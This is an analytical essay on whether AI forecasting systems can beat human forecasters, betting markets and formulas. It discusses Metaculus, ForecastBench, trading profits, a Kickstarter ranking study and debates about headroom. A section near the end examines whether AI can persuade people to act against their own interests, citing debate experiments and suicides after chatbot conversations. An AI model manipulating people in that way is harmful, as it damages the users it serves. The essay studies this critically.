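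Goel and colleagues had anticipated the objection about evenly matched teams. They repeated the football analysis on the 37 per cent of games in which a team with a winning record met one with a losing record. The constant forecast got worse, with an error of 15.1 points, but the formula's error was 13.5 and the Las Vegas market's was 13.2. So knowing the teams' records helped more when the teams were unequal, but the market's advantage over the formula stayed small. Alexander isn't convinced, because political forecasters have done much better than this. The football market's Brier score was about 0.04 better than the score from always saying 50 per cent, while Metaculus's Pro forecasters beat that baseline by about 0.13 on their own questions.

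That comparison shows that football is harder to predict than the typical Metaculus question, but not that Metaculus questions leave more room for a better forecaster, since any informed person would get some of them nearly right. Alexander also had an AI coding tool repeat the sports analysis with recent prices from Polymarket and Kalshi, two large prediction markets. The tool reported almost the same result as in 2010, but he couldn't follow its reasoning and doesn't vouch for the result.

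For films, the simple formula already contained most of the important information, including the number of screens a film opens on. That number limits how many tickets the film can sell at its opening. Cinemas presumably also choose it according to the audience they expect, so it is partly an expert forecast.

Neither side's percentages measure the irreducible error. In football, the market's squared error was still 84 per cent of the constant forecast's. Some of that error was certainly chance, and some may have been avoidable with facts that nobody in 2010 knew how to use. The similar scores don't show how much was chance, as with the 160 teams in the Fragile Families Challenge.

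### Why prices are hard to beat

A trader who finds a predictable error in a price can profit from it, and the trading removes the error. Suppose a contract that pays a dollar if a team wins costs 60 cents, but a formula shows that teams in this position win 65 per cent of the time. Each contract then earns the buyer 5 cents on average, so people who know the formula buy until the price nears 65 cents. After that, the formula no longer helps traders beat the market. Economists call a market *efficient* when its prices already reflect the available information.

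Goel and colleagues looked for errors that football gamblers had not corrected. They built a formula that adjusted the market's expected margin for which teams were playing and whether the home team was the favourite. Its error was 13.3 points, the same as the market's. This rules out simple mistakes, such as consistently overrating a popular team, but not errors that take more data or a better method to find.

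Trading seems to help even when the money isn't real. McKenzie (2013), in *Predicting box office with and without markets*, compared the Hollywood Stock Exchange with an online prediction game on 141 films. Both were accurate overall, but forecast too much for films that earned little and too little for those that earned a lot, and these errors were smaller on the exchange. (Some of this pattern would appear even with perfect forecasts, because films that do surprisingly badly end up among the low earners.)

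Some prices are easier to beat than others. Traders have no reason to correct an error smaller than the trading fee, and an error may go unnoticed where few people trade. According to *Automated Oracle*, a survey of forecasting systems by the blogger accelxr, more than half of the questions on Manifold have fewer than 12 forecasters.

The market price also becomes a harder baseline to beat as AI systems start to trade. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of Mantic, told Hürriyet Daily News that customers already use the company's forecasts in their trading decisions. Veniamin Veselovsky of Preseen expects AI systems to dominate Kalshi and Polymarket soon. If he is right, a new system that only matches the price may be matching other AI systems rather than people.

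### AI against the price

On ForecastBench, most AI systems did worse than the market price, even though their prompts could include an earlier price. A stricter test used 1,610 questions from heavily traded prediction markets. accelxr reports that the AIA Forecaster system had a Brier score of 0.126 on these, while the market price had 0.111. A combination of the two did better than either, with a score of 0.106.

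A forecast can therefore be less accurate than the market price and still improve it when the two are averaged. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.6, the price is 0.7 and the AI's forecast is 0.45. The AI is further from the truth, but the average, 0.575, is closer than either. The improvement from adding the AIA Forecaster's forecasts to the price suggests that it used information traders had missed, or weighed the same news differently.

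Such systems depend heavily on web search. On another set of market questions, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it. The score without search was much worse than it would have got by always saying 50 per cent. Search can also lead a system to other people's forecasts, so part of a good score may come from copying. The same problem affects the Financial Times test on Federal Reserve decisions, in which the AI relied heavily on market figures.

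### What a profit proves

Copying the market price earns nothing, so a profit looks like better evidence of skill. The forecasting company FutureSearch, whose system came fifth in the September Metaculus Cup, bets on Kalshi when its AI disagrees with the price. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that FutureSearch's portfolio had grown 6 per cent since June from an initial $100,000. A developer at Preseen had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. Hürriyet Daily News identifies him as Preseen co-founder Theo Summer and reports that he used AI tools.

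How likely is luck to produce such gains? Imagine a gambler with no skill who makes only fair bets. Whatever the strategy, this gambler's average final balance equals the starting balance. If the chance of ending with ten times the money were more than one in ten, the average would be higher than that, because a balance can't fall below zero to compensate. The same reasoning applies to any multiple:

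chance of reaching the final sum by luck ≤ starting sum ÷ final sum

The limit is about 1 in 55,000 for Summer. It is 94 per cent for FutureSearch, because a gambler could make 6 per cent by staking the whole $100,000 on a contract that costs 94 cents. So the 6 per cent gain by itself is almost no evidence of skill. A record of hundreds of small bets that mostly paid off could be much stronger evidence than the total gain.

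The figure for Summer also needs adjusting for selection, because journalists hear about the traders who got rich. If a million people without skill gambled everything in pursuit of a gain like his, up to 18 would succeed. But he wasn't a random Kalshi user, since his company's bot also beat every human in a Metaculus contest on financial questions, according to Astral Codex Ten. If the developers of all 274 bots in Metaculus's summer tournament had tried the same thing without skill, the chance that even one would succeed would be at most half a per cent. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, as long as the reported sums are right and he didn't add money along the way.

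Selection explains much more in contests between trading bots. The start-up Nof1 gave eight leading AI models $10,000 each to trade US technology stocks for two weeks, and repeated this under four sets of rules. Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* (May 2026) reports that the models together lost about a third of their capital and that only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. If each model independently had a 6-in-32 chance of a profit, a contest among eight would have at least one profitable model 81 per cent of the time. Bloomberg also cites a count of 11 such contests by the blog Flat Circle. At least one model made money in all 11, but the median model was profitable in only two.

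Profits also depend on how much a trader stakes. Suppose two traders with identical forecasts each start with $100 and buy contracts at 50 cents on events that happen 60 per cent of the time. They make 100 bets in a row and win 60. The trader who stakes a fifth of the balance each time finishes with about $750. The one who stakes half finishes with about $3, because each loss halves the balance and a win adds only 50 per cent.

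A trader who staked a fifth of their money on each of these bets would need about 540 of them to multiply it as much as Summer did, or fewer than three a day for seven months. His gain therefore doesn't require unusually accurate forecasts, although in practice a trader can't keep increasing the stakes without moving the price.

Leverage, or trading with borrowed money, raises the stakes further. An investor who holds stocks worth ten times their own money loses half of that money if the market falls 5 per cent. The investment firm Elm Wealth (2026) asked AI models to play a trading game as a typical wealthy, middle-aged investor with all their savings at risk. Claude and ChatGPT made money, according to the version of Elm Wealth's article republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026), but Elm Wealth judged that all the models had bet too much. It noted that the US stock market had moved by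 more than 5 per cent on 23 days since 2000.

Even with sensible stakes, profit and Brier score can rank forecasters differently. Suppose an event has a true probability of 60 per cent, its contract costs 50 cents, and an AI forecasts 80 per cent. The AI's expected Brier score is 0.28, worse than the market price's 0.25. Yet each contract it buys returns 60 cents on average, because the true probability, like the AI's forecast, is above the price. Prophet Arena, a benchmark that uses live Kalshi questions, calculates both measures. accelxr reports that some models with mediocre accuracy had strong simulated returns there because they did well on sports upsets.

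A trader can also profit by being faster. A person may need several hours to find and value a mispriced contract, and can then invest perhaps a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI system can do this for hundreds of contracts a week. Summer told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't repeat his gain, because his AI had taken most of the easy profits on Kalshi and similar systems had begun to compete for the rest. His profit is good evidence that AI can find neglected errors in prices, but much weaker evidence that it forecasts heavily traded questions better than the market does, or better than a superforecaster who spent as long looking.

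### Ranking start-ups without a price

AI has done much better against people on questions with no market price. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), a draft paper led from the University of Michigan, tested whether language models could predict which of 30 US technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. All the projects had launched after the models' training cutoffs, and the researchers filed the forecasts publicly before the fundraising ended, so nobody could have looked up the answers.

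Models and people read the same 500-word summaries, which left out the project's name and the money raised so far. Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, once in each order, making 870 comparisons. Its ranking was based on how often it picked each project. The researchers split the same 870 comparisons among 346 managers, who did three each. They also paid three investors with business-school training to rank all 30 projects on camera without technology.

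| | Correlation with the true ranking | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

Random guessing would put 50 per cent of pairs in the right order. (The paper's introduction gives the best human's score as "roughly 60%", but the detailed results give 67 per cent.) The best model's lead over the managers is statistically strong (p = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.063).

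Thirty projects are a small sample, and comparing them in pairs doesn't make it larger. Each project appears in 29 pairs, so one unexpected success can spoil 29 predictions at once. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.74 from 30 cases is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.87. Gemini was also the best of about 20 models, so its score was probably helped by some luck. Several versions of GPT-5 did almost as well, at 0.67 to 0.71, but their rankings were so similar that they add little independent evidence.

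The managers did surprisingly well on a measure that matters more to an investor, the money raised by their top five picks. These raised 85 per cent as much as the true top five, whereas the best investor's picks raised only 50 per cent as much. But this measure depends on very few projects. Judging by the paper's figures, the true top five raised almost nine-tenths of all the money, and the largest of them, at $481,926, accounted for about two-fifths of their total, so anyone who left it out could score no more than about 60 per cent.

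Combining forecasts didn't help here, though it had helped with the AIA Forecaster and the market price. A ranking that merged Gemini's with the best investor's had a correlation of 0.67, lower than Gemini's alone. The investor had read the same summary as Gemini and interpreted it less accurately, so the investor had little to add. A market price, by contrast, can contain information from thousands of people who each know something different.

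The lack of a price also helps explain why the gap between AI and people was so large. Nobody had been able to correct the managers' mistakes by trading against them for profit. The managers, who had experience of evaluating business options but not necessarily of investing, were also much easier to beat than a betting market or a panel of superforecasters. They might have come much closer to the AI if they had seen how much money each project had already raised, as Kickstarter backers can. The main comparison also didn't include a simple formula, although Goel and colleagues found that two facts about a film predicted its takings almost as well as a market did.

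Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test with 26 new projects. The correlations were slightly lower, and the models that had done well the first time tended to do well again. No people took part in the second test, so the evidence that AI beats people at this task comes only from the first 30 projects.

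## How close human forecasters are to the limit

AI ranked start-up projects far better than managers did, but on ForecastBench and in the Metaculus tournaments it has only matched the best human forecasters. How much more it can improve depends on headroom, the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance. Nobody has measured headroom for world events. Some people who have thought hard about it expect almost none, while others expect AI to forecast far better than the best humans.

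### The argument that little is left to gain

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for small headroom in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, with people staying in control. They discuss forecasting to explain why superhuman chess programs are a poor guide to what AI will do elsewhere. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

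- Machines are far ahead of people at chess because chess rewards fast calculation, and people calculate slowly.
- Few real-world tasks reward speed in this way. For those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build automated tools to handle the fast parts and keep control of the whole.
- In many other tasks, a large part of the error is irreducible, and trained people are already close to that limit. Two examples are forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own interests.
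- Therefore, AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at either of these.

The prediction holds AI to a high standard by comparing it with trained people, particularly those working in teams, and especially teams with simple automated tools. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the prediction is imprecise, because they don't know how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration in forecasting or limited patience in persuasion.

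Calibration could decide a close contest. Suppose a team gives a 90 per cent chance to events that happen 80 per cent of the time. This adds 0.01 to its Brier score, half the lead that superforecasters had over the best AI model on ForecastBench in October 2025. A program could remove the error by changing every 90 to an 80, without using any information about the events. It is unclear whether an AI that won only because it was better calibrated would count against the prediction.

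Scott Alexander replied that evolution never selected people for good Brier scores, so there is no reason to think human forecasters have reached the maximum accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answered that they don't think biology sets the limit on human ability. People forecast elections better than their ancestors could have because they have polls, statistics and training. The irreducible error isn't fixed either, since better polls lower it. They argue that forecasting, unlike chess, needs only fairly simple calculation, so a trained team with simple tools can achieve almost all the accuracy the data allow.

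The answer appeared in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in September 2025. Superforecasters were still clearly ahead of AI then, so the answer doesn't cover the 2026 results.

### Speed and tools

A forecaster doesn't need fast reactions, but speed may still help. Robert de Neufville, the forecaster who works with Preseen, writes in Telling the Future that a language model can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week. Metaculus's Pro forecasters had three days for each question. If more research makes a forecast more accurate, a fast system will beat a slow one whenever both have a deadline. The leading Metaculus bots did score better with extra steps, most of which involve more research or more forecasts per question. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a team of people can divide up the research and use software for the tedious parts.

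That reply depends on which software the team may use. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay from 2026, objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's broader claim that AI is in no useful sense more intelligent than people using AI. The essay calls this claim roughly true by construction, because any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the people using it. Their prediction about forecasting is less open to this objection because it mentions only "simple automated tools". That phrase would cover a program that averages the team's forecasts, but hardly a system that reads 200 sources and produces its own probability.

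A fairer test would compare a team that uses the best AI with the same AI working alone. If the team is no more accurate, the people are adding nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this has happened in chess, where a human partner can hardly do better than play the program's moves. In forecasting, the results are mixed. Adding the best investor's ranking to Gemini's made it worse in the Kickstarter test, but adding market prices, which come largely from human traders, improved the AIA Forecaster's predictions.

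*AI is Not Normal Technology* also gives an example of a large lead that didn't come from speed. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins with about 90 per cent accuracy, where earlier efforts had levelled off at about 40 per cent. AlphaFold is a good reason to doubt that AI pulls far ahead only in tasks like chess. But most of the proteins it was tested on have a definite shape that is largely determined by their chemical sequence, so there was little irreducible error and a lot left to discover. Its success doesn't show that elections contain a similar undiscovered pattern.

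### A low limit in one task

Daniel Reeves expects AI to become at most slightly better than people at forecasting, but he argues in AGI Friday that we can't infer anything from this about other tasks. He compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game in which the cards decide everything. AI can't become better than a child at Candy Land, and nobody would take this as a sign that AI is weak in general.

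Reeves therefore disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that chess is an exception. He sees chess, mathematics and programming as early examples of what will happen in most fields, and forecasting as the exception. He is talking about the next couple of years, and allows that a superintelligence might forecast much better.

Alexander gives the forecasting contest more weight, calling it "a great test case" in Astral Codex Ten. If AI reaches the level of the best human forecasters and stops there, he thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research, at least in the near term. If AI far surpasses those forecasters, he would expect it to do the same in other skills.

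A large AI lead would be much easier to interpret than a plateau. If AI moved far ahead of trained teams with simple tools, that would refute both Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction and Reeves's. If AI stopped near the human level, the cause might be chance in the events themselves, but it might also be that language models learn mostly from what people write and can't easily surpass it, or that developers haven't yet found a better method. The accuracy of hurricane forecasts had also levelled off before DeepMind's model improved on it.

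Even a plateau caused by chance would support only part of Narayanan and Kapoor's view. As the Candy Land example shows, an unpredictable task limits everyone who attempts it. Forecasting scores can't establish whether people are also close to the limit in scientific research.

### Alexander's three estimates

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters at about 70 per cent, and the chance that it will level off at or slightly above them at about 30. He measures skill on an approximate scale derived from Metaculus results:

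| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Always says 50 per cent | −20 |
| Average person | 0 |
| Best general AI model | 20 |
| Combined forecast of a crowd | 25 |
| Best specialised AI system | 30 |
| Professional forecasters | 35 |
| Samotsvety, a team of top forecasters | 40–50 |
| Perfect knowledge of every outcome | 100 |

He guesses at AI's maximum score by assuming that AI will improve on the best human forecasters by as much as some earlier advance improved on what came before it. Three different advances give maximum scores of 56, 65 and 85.

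The estimate of 56 uses Reeves's own data, in which markets cut the root-mean-square error (RMSE) of simple formulas by 3 to 6 per cent. Alexander converts this to a Brier score and then to his scale, but doesn't show the calculation. One can get the same answer by assuming that a forecaster's distance from 100 is proportional to the Brier score:

new score = 100 − (100 − old score) × (1 − reduction in RMSE)²

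A 6 per cent reduction would give 56 (100 − 50 × 0.94²) if the starting point is Samotsvety's 50, but only 43 if it is the professionals' 35.

Alexander gets the estimate of 65 by supposing that AI will beat Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety beats professional forecasters. If Samotsvety scores 50, that lead is 15 points, so AI would score 65.

Alexander bases his estimate of 85 on an analogy with chess. He puts the handicap that the best programs can give top players at 2.4 pawns and rounds it up to three. He estimates that three pawns are worth about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster, and treats Samotsvety's 15-point lead over the professionals as the equivalent gap in forecasting. His arithmetic is hardest to follow at this step, because adding three times 15 points to 50 would give 95, not 85. Using the unrounded 2.4 would give 86.

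All three estimates appear to start from Samotsvety's score of 50, which comes from the team's own account of its record. Alexander describes that account as "something of an advertisement", and a reviewer told him that 40 would be more realistic in messier conditions. The lower figure changes the results a lot:

| Size of the AI's advance | If Samotsvety scores 50 | If Samotsvety scores 40 |
|---|---|---|
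| From simple formula to market | 56 | 47 |
| From professionals to Samotsvety | 65 | 45 |
| Three pawns in chess | 95 (Alexander gives 85) | 55 |

If Samotsvety were at 40, AI would finish 5 to 15 points ahead of the best human team, compared with 6 to 35 points in Alexander's version.

A bigger problem is that the size of a past advance doesn't show where the limit is. Markets were slightly better than formulas in 2010, but some other method might have been better than both. Samotsvety's lead shows that professional forecasters could have improved, but not how much Samotsvety still could. The chess comparison is at least about the distance to perfect play, but only mistakes keep a grandmaster from playing perfectly, while chance also keeps a forecaster from scoring 100. Nobody knows how much of the forecaster's gap is due to chance.

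Alexander warns that his calculations relied increasingly on AI, and says the limit could be quite different if AI turns out to be a much bigger or smaller advance than earlier ones. His estimates help show what various amounts of headroom would look like, but they provide little support for his figure of 70 per cent.

He also suggests that the room for improvement depends on the question. A game between evenly matched teams may be close to a coin flip for any forecaster, but whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 might depend mainly on facts about AI and economics that a brilliant enough forecaster could work out today. If so, forecasting has no single limit, and an average over many questions could hide large room for improvement on a few important ones.

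AI forecasters have been gaining about 0.9 points a month on this scale, and this trend should help show how close human forecasters are to the limit. At that rate, a system that scores 30 would pass the professionals in about six months and reach 50 in about 22 months. In July 2026, Alexander expected a decisive answer after two years, which fits this timeline.

### How to estimate a limit

Martin and colleagues, who studied how posts spread on Twitter, start by defining what a limit would be. They treat success as a mixture of skill and luck:

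success = f(skill) + luck

Skill here means every stable quality that affects the result, such as how appealing a post is and how many followers its author has. Luck is whatever still varies when all of those are the same. The share of the variation that comes from luck is:

F = average variance among cases with equal skill ÷ total variance

The best possible R², the fraction of the variance that a perfect model could explain, is 1 − F, where F is the fraction due to luck. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of post, one averaging 10 shares and the other 30. The difference between the two kinds contributes a variance of 100. If luck adds a variance of 300 within each kind, F is 300 ÷ 400, or 0.75, and even a perfect model has an R² of 0.25.

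Researchers cannot observe skill directly, so they approximate it with more and more data, try several kinds of model, and see where accuracy stops rising. Martin and colleagues did this with 852 million posts from February 2015. Models that used only the content had an R² below 0.05, even when they included how widely the same link had spread before. Basic facts about the author, such as the number of followers, gave almost 0.2. Adding the author's past success raised this to 0.42, or 0.48 for posts with complete data. Adding everything else hardly helped, and past success alone did almost as well as all the data together.

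When accuracy stops rising like this, the data probably contain no more useful information, but different data might still improve the forecasts, as people's stated plans did for Dutch births. Likewise, AI systems and Pro forecasters who get similar scores on Metaculus may be near the limit of what anyone could know, or they may be reading the same news.

A simulated world avoids this difficulty because researchers can rerun it from the same starting point. Martin and colleagues built a network of 7 million accounts in which each account that shared a post could pass it on to its followers. They ran the process 1,000 times for each combination of starting account and post appeal, 8 billion runs in all. Runs with the same combination could differ only through luck.

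When all posts were equally appealing, the best possible R² was about 0.93 at the settings most like Twitter. When appeal varied by 15 per cent from post to post, the limit fell to 0.60, even for a predictor who knew exactly how appealing each post was. The likely reason is that the most appealing posts sometimes spread very widely and sometimes barely spread, so their reach varies most. The limit also fell in a version where all posts were equally appealing but the predictor had only an estimate of their appeal. As the typical error rose from 20 to 30 per cent, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6.

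The best real model's 0.48 is not far below 0.60, so Martin and colleagues think they were close to a practical limit. But their simulated network leaves out features of the real one, such as clusters of friends and users' limited attention. They expect the general pattern to hold in a more realistic simulation, though the exact limits might change.

Each set of historical circumstances has only one outcome, so nobody can check whether a 70 per cent chance of war was the right figure. In a computer game, the simulator and the world are the same thing. Astral Codex Ten points out that researchers can therefore observe the whole distribution of outcomes in Freeciv, the game that the Forecasting Research Institute uses to study causal forecasts.

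Suppose that two civilisations go to war in 600 of 1,000 replays from the same saved game. The true probability of war is 60 per cent, give or take 3 points. A forecaster who said 70 per cent has an expected Brier score of 0.25, of which 0.24 is irreducible and 0.01 is avoidable. In the real world, the situation would occur only once. The forecaster would score 0.09 if war broke out and 0.49 if it didn't, and researchers couldn't separate the forecaster's error from chance. With replays, researchers could average the avoidable part over many saved games to measure directly how far forecasters are from the limit.

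The result would still depend on what the forecasters were told. If they saw only a summary of the game, they couldn't be expected to know the odds from the exact position, and the researchers would need to replay many different games that fit the same summary. The result would also measure how much forecasters could improve at predicting Freeciv games, where a program controls the other civilisations and the rules never change.

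### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests, which is the kind of persuasion that would make AI dangerous. They don't deny that AI can change people's opinions.

Most experiments test something easier than persuading a person to do serious harm. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI. Others could give up a £20 bonus to charity. People give up nothing by believing a claim, and they often donate without any pressure, so neither test shows whether AI could talk someone into a seriously harmful act. The same objection applies to any experiment that measures success by charitable donations, even if the AI raises far more money than a professional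 fundraiser.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that evidence is already starting to contradict the prediction. It cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than people in one-to-one debates. The experiment compares GPT-4 directly with people, but changing one's mind in a debate isn't acting against one's interests. The essay also mentions people who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. The harm in these cases is grave, but they don't establish how much the chatbot contributed or whether a person would have had less influence.

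To test the prediction as worded, researchers would have to let AI and trained people each try to persuade participants to do something that actually leaves them worse off. Ethical rules make this hard to do when the losses are more than small. Reeves rejects forecasting as a guide to AI's future but tentatively accepts persuasion as a fair test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view. He doubts that AI is superhuman at persuasion yet.

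### Equal, slightly better or better enough to matter

People who argue about AI forecasters often switch between claiming that AI equals the best human forecasters, that it is slightly better, and that it is better by enough to change decisions.

There is good evidence that AI now forecasts about as well as top human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute reported likely parity in July 2026, and AI was level with the Pros in Metaculus's spring and summer tournaments. Narayanan and Kapoor, Reeves and Alexander can all accept this. The forecasting prediction is that AI won't gain a meaningful lead over trained people, and AI can catch up with them without contradicting it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* therefore goes too far when it treats AI's progress against superforecasters as evidence that the prediction is already failing.

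Some signs suggest that AI is slightly better than human forecasters, such as the Metaculus Cup win that Hindustan Times reported in September and Cassi's lead on ForecastBench's market questions, but both could be luck. Reeves expects a small lead, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction also allows for one because it includes the word "meaningfully".

No test has yet shown AI leading human forecasters by enough to settle the dispute between Alexander and the others. Even if one did, the humans in it might not be the kind Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. The Metaculus Pros, who can work together and use software, are closer to that kind than the 2024 ForecastBench panel, to which Good Judgment objects.

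Alexander illustrates how much a lead would matter with a hypothetical event that a prediction market gives a 50 per cent chance and that then happens. He calculates that, on average, an AI with a score of 56 would have given the event a 54 per cent chance, one with a score of 65 would have given it 56 per cent, and one with a score of 85 would have given it 62 per cent.

An improvement of 4 points sounds tiny, but the average conceals much larger differences. Suppose that a market gives 50 per cent to a large set of questions, and an AI correctly sees that half of them have a 64 per cent chance and half have a 36 per cent chance. Of the events that happen, 64 per cent come from the likelier half, so the AI's average forecast for those events is:

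0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36% = 54%

This AI correctly disagrees with the market by 14 points on every question. Its expected Brier score is 0.23, compared with the market's 0.25. By the sample-size formula used earlier, confirming this lead would take about 370 such questions. To average 62 per cent, the AI would have to split the questions into groups with chances of about 75 and 25 per cent.

The value of such a lead depends on the decision. Suppose a company can pay $50,000 to protect itself against an event that would cost it $100,000. With the market's forecast of 50 per cent, it loses $50,000 on average whether or not it buys protection. With the AI's forecasts, it can buy protection when the chance is 64 per cent and take the risk when the chance is 36 per cent, which lowers its average cost to $43,000. But if protection costs $70,000, the company should take the risk at 36, 50 or 64 per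 cent, so the better forecasts don't save it any money.

AI can also affect decisions without being more accurate than people, because it is much cheaper and faster. Alexander used FutureSearch's system to estimate the chance that the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and came out at 7 per cent. Preseen's system gave 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 per cent, depending on how one read the question. These forecasts are similar, but they could all be wrong. Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters would charge tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks, so hardly anyone would hire one to decide whether to donate to a charity that fights colds.

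Cheap forecasts make no difference if people ignore them. Alexander also asked both systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, a cause on which his movement was spending heavily. Their forecasts were 1 and 2.2 per cent. He decided that AI forecasters were probably not good at this kind of question, and did not give up on the treaty.

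## What the cases say about when AI will outperform people

The seven cases differ in how much the players or forecasters can see, how much depends on chance, and how easily a machine can practise.

| Case | What is hidden | Chance | Simulator | Time until the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Nothing | None | Exact | Minutes to hours |
| Games with hidden information or dice | Cards or pieces (nothing in backgammon) | None to large | Exact | Minutes to hours |
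| Weather | Conditions between measurements | Grows with the length of the forecast | Approximate | Hours to two weeks |
| Individual lives | Most of what affects the person | Large, but the share is unknown | None | Months to years |
| ForecastBench | Much, depending on the question | Varies by question | None | A week to ten years |
| Metaculus tournaments | Much, depending on the question | Varies by question | None | Weeks to months |
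| Sports, films, start-ups and prices | Injuries, plans, other traders' information | Large in sport, smaller for films | None | Hours to months |

The people whom the machines had to match also differ.

| Case | Human comparison group | When machines drew level | Latest measured margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | World champions | Chess 1997–2006, Go 2016–17 | Chess: almost 700 Elo above the best human rating (2020) |
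| Games with hidden information or dice | Professionals and top-ranked players | Two-player poker 2017, Stratego 2025 | Stratego: 15 wins, 4 draws, 1 loss |
| Weather | US hurricane forecasters, who use models | 2025, for storm tracks | Three-day Atlantic position error 18% lower |
| Individual lives | Clinicians and other professionals | By 1954 | About 10% more accurate on average (2000) |
| ForecastBench | Superforecasters' forecasts from July 2024 | Probably by July 2026 | Too small to measure |
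| Metaculus tournaments | Ten Pro forecasters | Spring 2026 | 0.26 points behind, give or take about 6 |
| Sports, films, start-ups and prices | Betting markets, or managers for start-ups | Ahead of managers by 2026, still behind busy markets | Brier score 0.126 against the market's 0.111 |

The order in which machines overtake people only partly follows how noisy the tasks are. Chess came before hurricanes, and world events came near the end. But formulas had matched professionals at predicting individual lives by 1954, before anyone had written a complete chess program, even though that task combines hidden information, a lot of chance, slow feedback and no simulator.

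When AI will outperform people at a task depends on how good people are at it as well as how hard it is for a machine. A chess grandmaster has played thousands of games and learned the result of each, but a clinician may never hear what happened to a patient. This lack of feedback makes lives hard to predict and also keeps people from getting good at predicting them. Chess programs therefore had to match very well-trained people, while a formula only had to weigh a few facts more consistently than a professional did.

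AI didn't overtake people at all the clean tasks at the same time, either. Chess and Go look identical in the first table, but a computer beat Lee Sedol at Go 19 years after one beat Kasparov at chess, mainly because nobody could write a good formula for scoring a Go position. Stratego players stayed ahead of AI until 2025, the same year that an AI model beat the official hurricane forecasters at predicting storm tracks.

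A task's cleanliness is a better guide to how far machines pull ahead after they draw level. The best chess programs on the Swedish rating list gained about 58 Elo points a year from 1984 to 2006, when they passed the best human rating, and about 47 a year from then until 2020. They hardly slowed down at the human level, because nothing about the game makes that level special. In predicting individual lives, by contrast, decades of better methods and larger datasets have added little to simple formulas. (Seven cases with seven different human groups can only suggest a pattern.)

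### What AI researchers expected in 2016

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016 about 32 tasks, including games and practical work. For six of these tasks, the table gives the median year by which respondents thought AI would have an even chance of doing the task.

| Task | Expected | What happened |
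|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019, but didn't play in the tournament |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time, using video of the screen | 2022 | DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, but read data from the game directly |
| Beat the best Go players after only as many practice games as they have played | 2034 | AlphaGo Zero needed millions of games |
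| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | 2022 | No robot could by then |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | Language models could by about 2023 |
| Prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals, routinely and without help | 2059 | Language models can already solve important open problems, according to Telling the Future |

Six tasks are too few to show how accurate the researchers were overall, but their mistakes show no clear split between games and practical work. They were about right on poker, too optimistic about laundry and too pessimistic about essays. Mathematics has fixed rules and proofs that a computer can check, yet AI seems to be decades ahead of their forecast there.

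The wording of a question also made a large difference. AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol when the researchers gave their date for Go, so they were predicting how efficiently a program could learn. The effect is even larger for questions about AI in general. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automated by 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be much closer. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before.

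### When AI would match human forecasters

On a 2025 podcast, the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. Bastani and colleagues cited the disagreement that October and agreed with Cowen, because extending the ForecastBench scores in a straight line gave a date of late 2026. Others made similar predictions over the next few months.

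| Who predicted it | When | Predicted date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | 2025 | 2035–2040 | Probable parity in July 2026 |
| Cowen | 2025 | 2026–2027 | Probable parity in July 2026 |
| ForecastBench trend, all questions | October 2025 | November 2026 (95% range: December 2025 to January 2028) | Probable parity in July 2026 |
| ForecastBench trend, dataset questions | October 2025 | June 2026 | AI drew level in May 2026 |
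| ForecastBench trend, market questions | October 2025 | March 2026 | An AI system was ahead by July 2026 |
| Median superforecaster, expert and member of the public | February 2026 | 2028, 2030 and 2033 | Parity in July 2026, but no clear lead |
| Metaculus, AI passes its user community | February 2026 | April 2026 | Not yet in May 2026 |
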